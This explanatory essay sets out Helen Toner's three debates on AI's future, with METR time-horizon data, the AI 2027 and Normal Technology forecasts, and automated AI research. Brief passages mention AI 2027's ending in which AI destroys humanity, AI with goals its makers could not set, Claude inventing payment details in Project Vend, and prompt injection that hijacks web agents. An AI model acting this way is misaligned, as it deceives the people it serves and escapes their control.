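# Helen Toner's three unresolved debates about the future of AI

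## The talk, the essay and the disagreement they try to explain

Helen Toner's three unresolved debates are an attempt to explain why experts disagree about the future of artificial intelligence. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set them out in 2025 in a talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, and then in an essay. She starts by observing that well-informed people keep giving contradictory accounts of AI, each of which seems partly true. She traces much of the contradiction to three technical questions that nobody can yet settle. The first is how far the current paradigm, the line of development that produced today's language models, can go. The second is how much AI can improve AI, and the third is whether future AI systems will still be tools.

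Toner presents her examples in pairs. In 2022 there were headlines about deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI, hitting a wall, and then OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was having real trouble getting good results from ever larger models. On the same day OpenAI presented o3, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. François Chollet, a well-known sceptic, had created a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI to test machine intelligence, and he called o3's score on it a significant breakthrough. Toner's last pair is two long forecasts from April 2025. They were already the standard contrast by the time she spoke. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, staged a debate between the two visions on 6 May, which Kalish summarised in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*.

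The first forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 April. It tells the next few years as a story about an invented company, OpenBrain, which builds AI chiefly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 in the story, AI assistance makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. A year later the pace has tripled, and by the end of 2027 AI outdoes all humans at all tasks. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending, and in the race ending the AI destroys humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. Their group, the AI Futures Project, thought events in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI, with medians somewhat later.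 Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are likelier to come true, but a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had pushed the dates back within a year of publication.

The second forecast, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, followed on 15 April. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these with a new language model, a legal research tool that runs on it, and law firms taking up the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor find limits on speed at every stage. One example is a hospital program for predicting sepsis,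 which did well in testing partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Another example is the electric dynamo, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They want governments to avoid drastic restrictions and invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm.

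### The speaker and the record

Toner has been at CSET since its founding. People outside policy circles know her mostly for serving on OpenAI's board, where she was one of the four members who voted in 2023 to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to 80,000 Hours. When she gave the talk, she was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, the title Clearer Thinking used for her that February. By the autumn she was CSET's interim executive director, according to ChinaTalk.

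Toner gave the talk at *Technical Innovations for AI Policy*, a conference that the research organisation FAR.AI held in Washington with three think tanks on Saturday 31 May and Sunday 1 June 2025. FAR.AI dates the recording 30 May, but it gives the other first-day sessions the same date, so she probably spoke on the 31st. She published the essay version, *Unresolved debates about the future of AI*, on her Substack, Rising Tide, on 30 June. In early October she gave a separate talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, which she published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. That talk covers only the first debate, arguing that AI's abilities may stay very uneven, and she wrote it for an audience that tends to expect very powerful AI soon.

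### What the three questions cover and leave out

Toner restricts all three questions to how AI will evolve as a technology, leaving aside its effects on society and what anyone should do about it. This narrow scope helps people find which step of an argument they reject. The *AI 2027* story depends on a particular answer to each question: language models keep improving, automated research multiplies the pace of progress, and the resulting systems have goals their makers could not directly set. Someone who doubts only the second step may still expect very capable AI, just later, while someone who doubts only the third may accept the whole timetable and worry mainly about who controls the machines.

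She also sets aside the two numbers people in the field most like to compare. "Timelines to AGI" are forecasts of when someone will build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. "P(doom)" is a person's estimate of how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In the Washington talk, Toner says only that neither is as productive as her three questions. She explains her objection to timelines in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an April 2025 post, where she writes that experts use "AGI" in such different ways that the term confuses more than it clarifies. At The Curve, she suggested asking how crazy things are going to get, and how soon.

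Published forecasts support the complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which is judged by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science; forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives 2045 as the median forecast of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, for the full automation of remote work. These forecasts concern different events, so all three could be right, even though they look like a fifteen-year disagreement when grouped under the heading "AGI timelines".

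This is a stronger objection to the word "AGI" than to dates. A date for the AI Futures Project's superhuman coder is meaningful because the project defines the term fairly precisely, as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Toner herself uses dates in the April post, where she argues that even people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that this ought to be jarring. (A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this holds only in tech circles, and described a room of computational physicists laughing at the idea that AI would soon take their jobs.) One likely reason to drop P(doom) is that it combines a guess about the technology with guesses about how companies and governments will respond, so two people can both say 10% while disagreeing on every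 one of those guesses.

### How developers make a language model

Understanding the three debates requires some knowledge of how language models are trained. A language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the network would have given the actual next word or fragment a higher probability.

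The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was completely confident in the right answer. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the network as having something like reflexes early on, such as producing "you" after "Pleased to meet". After training on something like an internet's worth of text, it holds a vast amount of knowledge, because knowledge helps with prediction.

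At this stage, a model does little more than continue text. Developers next train it to respond to instructions, and then they use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person, another model or a checking program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Nobody has to write the ideal answer in advance, but the scorer has to recognise a good one. At The Curve, Toner credited this method with the rapid progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the result. There is no similarly clear check for planning an event or setting a business strategy.

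The two stories from December 2024 don't contradict each other, because they concern different phases of training. The newspaper was reporting on pre-training, where more scale was bringing disappointing returns, while the gains in o3 came largely from reinforcement learning on reasoning. Both stories were accurate, but readers took each as a verdict on AI progress as a whole.

### Reception, and the question of adoption

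An archive page of *Rising Tide* from that summer lists the essay with 350 likes and 39 comments, nearly twice the likes of the next most popular post there. Nobody seems to have published a sustained rebuttal. But Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, one of the two the essay tries to reconcile, contains an awkward objection to it, even though they wrote it before Toner gave her talk.

They think much of the dispute is about how slowly people and organisations adopt new technology, which none of Toner's questions covers. They write that their argument applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a September 2025 guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that a disappointing new model shouldn't win people over to their view, nor should a breakthrough turn people away from it. So a person could answer "very far" to Toner's first question and "a great deal"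 to her second, and still expect the economy to change over decades.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor as whether AI will, within two to ten years, begin improving itself in a loop that makes every estimate of its limits obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the systems, and that better technical design cannot remove them. The two sides define their dispute differently, and Toner's list includes only one side's version.

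Forecasts of jobs and growth seem to need a fourth question beyond Toner's three, about how quickly organisations will change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. No answer to Toner's three questions would have predicted those figures. People also disagree about how fast adoption is going now. Enthusiasts point to ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months, while Narayanan and Kapoor see people trying out something new, well before anyone has reorganised work around it.

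Adoption matters much less in some of the other arguments. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps one of its best models from the public and uses it for research, so the feedback loop needs only one adopter, the company that built the model. Adoption also matters less for misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisational change, and they base their case about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. Toner counts real-world use as a source of training data, and the need to try systems out in real organisations as a possible brake on automated research, but she leaves out the argument that slow adoption delays AI's effects.

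The argument about adoption also rests on a technical doubt. Yglesias contends that most AI optimists are really sceptics about superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor fit that description reasonably well. In a footnote to their guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so it depends at least partly on the answer to Toner's second question.

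They would probably still resist her premise that both forecasts hold some truth. The guide warns that mixing the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", and that if its authors are wrong, they are likely to be entirely wrong. Yet it also says that a reader can coherently accept their case about the economy without accepting their case about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees with them about the labour market but thinks they badly underrate the dangers.

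## How far can the current way of building AI go?

Toner's first debate is about how much further the current paradigm can advance the technology, apart from its adoption. People often phrase it as "is scale all you need?", meaning whether developers can reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger. Toner finds that question a little misguided, because developers have done more than enlarge GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model. They have also changed the architecture, found new ways of gathering and processing data, and more recently added reasoning and agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. She prefers to ask whether the field is on a good branch of the "tech tree", in which each technology makes others possible.

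If the branch is good, more work along it keeps improving AI. If it isn't, developers have to backtrack. They might only have to move to a neighbouring branch that still has much in common with today's models, or they might have to go much further back and give up deep learning, or build something very unlike a language model.

The branch metaphor makes the question fairer but harder to settle, because a defender of the paradigm can count nearly any successful addition as growth of the same branch. Someone who predicted in 2020 that text prediction alone would stall could point to the disappointing scale-ups of 2024, but on Toner's terms the branch was still growing because reasoning training had been added to it.

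### The case on each side

The argument that the current approach can go far starts from the past 10 to 15 years, which Toner sees as a series of small and medium-sized improvements with no great breakthrough. Researchers got reinforcement learning to work on games, then combined it with tree search and beat the best humans at Go. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrived in 2017 and was a large improvement on earlier networks, but not a new paradigm. If progress comes in steps of this size, it can continue without a revolutionary idea.

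Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested part of this history. They took a published model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. That fits Toner's account of accumulating gains, although the experiments were small and the benchmarks fairly easy.

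Toner also reports that researchers inside AI companies spend much of their time looking for things that bring gains when scaled up. In 2025 they thought they had found several that were still at an early stage, including reasoning training, images and other non-text data, and the training of agents. Adoption helps too, because people who use AI at work generate data for training the next system.

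On the other side, she lists problems that have persisted despite many predictions that they would be solved. Models make things up. They don't know when to say "I don't know", and they are poor at noticing a mistake and backtracking. They can do something impressive once without being able to do it 95 or 99 times in a hundred. Most have no body. And the gains from scaling pre-training seemed to be slowing, just as the next step up had begun to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

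Her most fundamental objection is that models have no good way to learn between one huge block of training and the use of their context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A model learns a great deal in training, and a user can then put information into the context window. By contrast, an employee who does a task for six months gets better at it, and may remember an old conversation when it becomes relevant. Some developers let a model keep and edit its own notes, but in 2025 Toner thought this wasn't really working yet.

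### METR's chart and what 50% means

For Toner, one chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, captures the whole debate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the human time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means the model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

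Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who helped introduce the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If it stood at one hour in early 2025, reaching a working month of about 167 hours would take 7.4 doublings, or 52 months, which puts a month-long horizon around the middle of 2029. Toner says people who extend the trend get 2030.

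Sceptics reply that a coin-flip chance of success isn't much use. A simple illustration shows how much the success rate matters. Assume that a model fails at a constant rate, like a machine that is equally likely to break down in any minute. With a 50% horizon of *h* minutes, its chance of completing a task of *t* minutes is

0.5^(*t*/*h*).

If *h* is 60, the chance is 90% for tasks of about 9 minutes and 99% only for tasks of about 52 seconds.

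METR's measurements are worse than the illustration. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. The measured horizon is probably shorter because the failures aren't random. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Presumably it also fails every time on some fairly short tasks.

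METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the 99% trend to look similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together. If that is right, requiring more reliability only delays when AI becomes useful. In the illustration, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which means a delay of about six doublings, or three and a half years at the old pace.

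Toner also mentions complaints that the chart's tasks are isolated from any wider context and cover only software and reasoning. METR accepts both. It compares models with a new hire or an outside contractor, not with somebody who knows the job. METR conceded in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

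Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later made a statistical criticism of the scale itself. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise up to early 2025 somewhat less impressive, because the leading models were then moving through the 2-to-30-minute range, but it doesn't diminish the growth since.

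### Taking jaggedness seriously

At The Curve, four months after the Washington talk, Toner argued that both readings of the chart could stay true for a long time, because AI may keep getting better and also keep failing in important ways. She called this unevenness jaggedness, a term she credits to Ethan Mollick, who co-authored a study of it. A model may be able to do one task but not another that seems about equally hard to people.

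One of her examples was a benchmark of PhD-level questions written so that a web search wouldn't answer them. The best models of 2024 got about half of them right, but struggled to determine whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Another of her examples was Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. But it passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, made up payment details, and sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

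Toner offered four reasons to expect this to continue. One is that some tasks are easier to check than others, and reinforcement learning needs a score. Arranging a summer of camps for three children isn't intellectually demanding, but it's hard to score. Another is that the context for some tasks is easier to give to a model. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's context window, but a colleague of Toner's who manages CSET's finances at Georgetown has to work through several awkward web portals and some out-of-date guidance, and know whom to email and call.

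Adversaries also make a difference. A military user of AI has an enemy with good reason to sabotage it, while a scientist using it in a laboratory does not. Agents on the open web face prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a page or message to hijack the model. The last source is physical work, which is a bigger part of "cognitive" jobs than people assume. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds parts for his experiments. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, which would count as remote work, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment. A reader who had taught an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic commented below the talk that it had been "damn near impossible".

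Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. Better scoring methods would reduce the problem of checking, and longer context windows would reduce the problem of context. But a more capable model would still face adversaries, because they can use more capable models too.

Toner contrasts her view with predictions of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over any remote job without the employer changing anything, and with the hope that automated research will fix whatever AI is still bad at. In her view, jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually beating people at nearly everything, and with severe disruption well before that. If one ability works well enough to run 100,000 times over while another barely works, the order in which abilities arrive affects who gains power and who is left vulnerable. She takes this as a reason to push ahead now with AI for biological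 and cyber defence, so that those uses don't lag behind. Jaggedness also suggests that people working with AI could outperform AI alone for quite a while, by covering for its weak spots.

### Horizons in 2026, and ordinary work

The time horizons METR measures have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on a newer set of tasks. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By then METR was running out of long tasks, and in May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented an updated evaluation in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and Faisal, citing The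 Information, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

| Model | METR's figure published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
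| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The old trend, starting from one hour in early 2025, would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026. Going from a 40-hour week to a working month takes two more doublings, which at the recent pace means the middle of 2027, two years ahead of the earlier calculation.

The same update supports Toner on jaggedness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

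Tests on real work show similar results. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's internal results. The company's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

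*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case against reading too much into METR's curve. Naam extended the benchmark trend to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes found in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes found in Google's. The gaps are smaller when compared model by model, but still large, at 33 and 41 times.

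Agents that finish nearly half of much longer tasks can still have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes if they fail at some kinds of task regardless of length. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which matters because no model could have an 80% horizon if that were true of more than a fifth of the short tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon still rose between June and October, but much more slowly than forecast. Naam's comparison is good evidence against assuming that benchmark horizons carry over to office work, but it doesn't show that the current approach has stopped improving.

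### Why the same models can prove theorems

The current way of building AI has had its most striking success in mathematics. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

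Models that can't reliably do an employee's tasks can solve a problem like this largely because the checker catches their mistakes. Suppose each attempt at some step has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. With 500 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and the checker throws out the failed ones. Hallucination and overconfidence then waste computing power but do little harm. Someone planning an event has no such checker and often gets only one attempt.

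Toner would expect this pattern, given her point about checking. The proof also weakens any sceptical argument that assumes language models can only rearrange known results. It is weaker evidence about work with no checker, and real attempts aren't independent of each other, since GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time.

### Pre-training picks up again

Toner's claim about slowing returns to pre-training can now be compared with OpenAI's own data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, measured after pre-training and before any later training. All were tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.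 This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year until February, and has risen at a rate of about 17% a year since.

Toner was right about the period she was describing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pre-training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The improvement in pre-training starts with GPT-5.3, so her point has held up poorly as a forecast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pre-training never hit a ceiling.

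The cause of the jump is still in dispute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pre-training, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the steep part of the line shows OpenAI catching up, and the line should flatten out. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the line's shape. Even gw's account, which makes the jump somewhat less impressive, is a problem for the sceptics of 2025, because it attributes the slowdown to one company's engineering trouble rather than to a limit of the method.

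Lower loss also doesn't translate neatly into ability. Kaplan, who released Anthropic's loss curve in December, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Broader capability indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. An earlier acceleration in capabilities is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

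### Learning on the job

These results bear much less on Toner's objection about learning. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means improving through experience after the main training has finished. METR's time horizon can't show whether a model has this ability, because the human in the comparison is a newcomer who hasn't had time to learn the job either. A model could reach a month-long horizon and still start every assignment without having learned anything from earlier ones.

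The gap should show up in comparisons with experienced staff. Hong's test at Epoch AI comes closer to such a comparison, although a model can miss an employer's standard for many other reasons. A better test would give a model the same job for six months and compare its work at the end with its work at the start. If better notes and longer context windows were enough for steady improvement, continual learning would be one more addition to the current branch. If improvement required a network that keeps changing safely as it works, developers might have to backtrack, though perhaps not very far.

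## How much can AI improve AI?

Toner's second debate goes back to 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

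Good assumed, without saying so, that design ability is what limits progress. But even a brilliant designer may have to wait months for an experiment to finish. He also assumed that designers get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good started from a machine that already outperforms people at everything, whereas the present dispute is about AI R&D automation, which is any use of AI that speeds up the work of making AI more capable. Such automation can begin long before AI outperforms people at everything.

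### Signs that the loop had started

In Washington, Toner gave three pieces of evidence that AI was already improving AI. One was that Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better algorithms, had sped up the training of a Gemini model by about 1%. That saves millions of dollars on a training run that costs hundreds of millions. But the feedback loop was weak, because doubling the speed of training would take about 70 such gains in a row.

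Toner next cited an informal survey in which Ajeya Cotra asked machine learning researchers and engineers how much AI tools helped them. Junior staff reported productivity gains of 10 to 150%, and senior staff 2 to 30%.

The last was that Claude had written about 80% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The figure comes from *Claude Code*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, in which the lead engineer, Boris Cherny, estimated the share at "maybe like 80, 90%". His colleague Cat Wu pointed out that people reviewed a lot of that code. Cherny still wrote some difficult parts by hand, because that was easier than explaining them to Claude. By January 2026 he said that AI wrote all of his code, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure across the company was 70 to 90%.

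The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work, because reading and correcting that code also takes time. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which 16 developers did tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. Afterwards the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. This gap is a good reason to distrust self-reports like those in Cotra's survey, though the trial isn't strong evidence that AI slows people down in general. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, notes that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, the main tool in the trial, and suspects that the tools take a lot of learning.

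METR began a larger experiment that August, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit. A later survey, METR (2026), asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The two measures can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard quickly hasn't saved days of work if nobody would have built it by hand.

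### What might slow it down

Toner reasons that if AI could do everything that AI researchers and engineers do, the speed of the loop would be limited by something like the available computing power. Other bottlenecks could keep it from running that fast. The biggest in 2025 was AI error, because someone had to look at everything the AI produced, run tests, and check that the tests worked. She thinks this is a large part of why the gains in Cotra's survey weren't higher.

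Even if AI made fewer errors, it might still lack research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running and how to interpret the results. A system with good taste might still need to run experiments in the physical world, or be used in a real company, to find out what works. Toner doesn't claim that any of these obstacles will last.

Narayanan had made the argument about deployment at more length that April in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra. He said that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which takes time. Cotra replied that companies might train AI mostly on games, code and simulations, and find that the skills carry over. They could then use it almost entirely for AI research, with just enough products to keep investors interested, and the rest of the world would feel the effects late and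 suddenly. Narayanan thought this unlikely but said that an AI learning a real-world skill mostly in a lab would be convincing evidence against his view.

Computing power may also limit progress before full automation. *AI 2027* depicts AI systems multiplying the pace of progress by doing research, but faster programming doesn't shorten a training run. The five AI researchers interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* in 2025 saw computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck.

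### Four models from a CSET workshop

In July 2025, CSET held a day-and-a-half closed workshop on these questions for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project took part. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold, and it describes four such pictures.

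In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of the research and the benefits compound. A productivity boost of perhaps 20% grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon solves that, and people are no longer involved. The fizzle model starts the same way, but the discoveries don't improve AI enough to keep the cycle going, and capabilities level off fairly early.

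Whether AI improving AI leads to an explosion or a fizzle depends on how much more work each doubling of its research ability takes than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and each doubling makes research run twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. The doublings speed up only if this factor is below two, and nobody knows whether it is for AI research.

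The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If automation makes 80% of the work 10 times faster, that part takes 8% of the original total time, and the remaining 20% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the whole job would be only five times faster. Toner and colleagues associate this model with a manageable pace and close human involvement. But 3.6 times is more than the tripling that *AI 2027* imagines for early 2027, so a bottleneck could keep people involved without making progress slow.

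The expanding pie model allows for very rapid progress too. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that going further requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, which in Amdahl's terms keeps adding to the 20% that people still have to do. One company employee at the workshop was using AI to generate about a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. Working out which of them are useful for training a model could then be a new job for a person.

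The workshop found that new evidence may not settle which model is right, because both camps can explain away results they didn't expect. Someone who expects slow progress may point out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the software connecting the model to the computer is poor, and that performance will jump once that software improves. When AI automates more tasks, the first person can reply that these were the tasks that are easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings AI closer to the next obstacle. People have likewise disagreed about OpenAI's falling pre-training loss, which some see as an acceleration and others as a company catching up.

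Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it now. They worried that people would understand less of the research as AI did more of it, and would have less time to react. Much of this could happen in secret, since companies often use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI has said it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

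To make surprises less likely, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and good evidence about those may arrive only shortly before full automation. They also want to know how large a task company staff hand over to AI, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Companies mostly decide for themselves how much of this to reveal. Policy options include disclosure rules and whistleblower protection, though strict rules could make companies less willing to share information informally.

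Full automation inside AI companies might also have less effect outside them than expected. Participants disagreed about whether a system that excels at AI research would do well in medicine or manufacturing. It might learn a new field from very little data, or it might need a long series of real experiments, each depending on the last, which would give governments some time to respond.

### What the companies reported in 2026

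Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives unusually detailed figures from inside a company. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

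Amdahl's law provides a rough check on that estimate. A fourfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up at least three quarters of the work. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of software engineering. Making that third eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.4 times as fast. So either Anthropic's staff greatly overestimated the benefit, or Claude was helping with much more than code.

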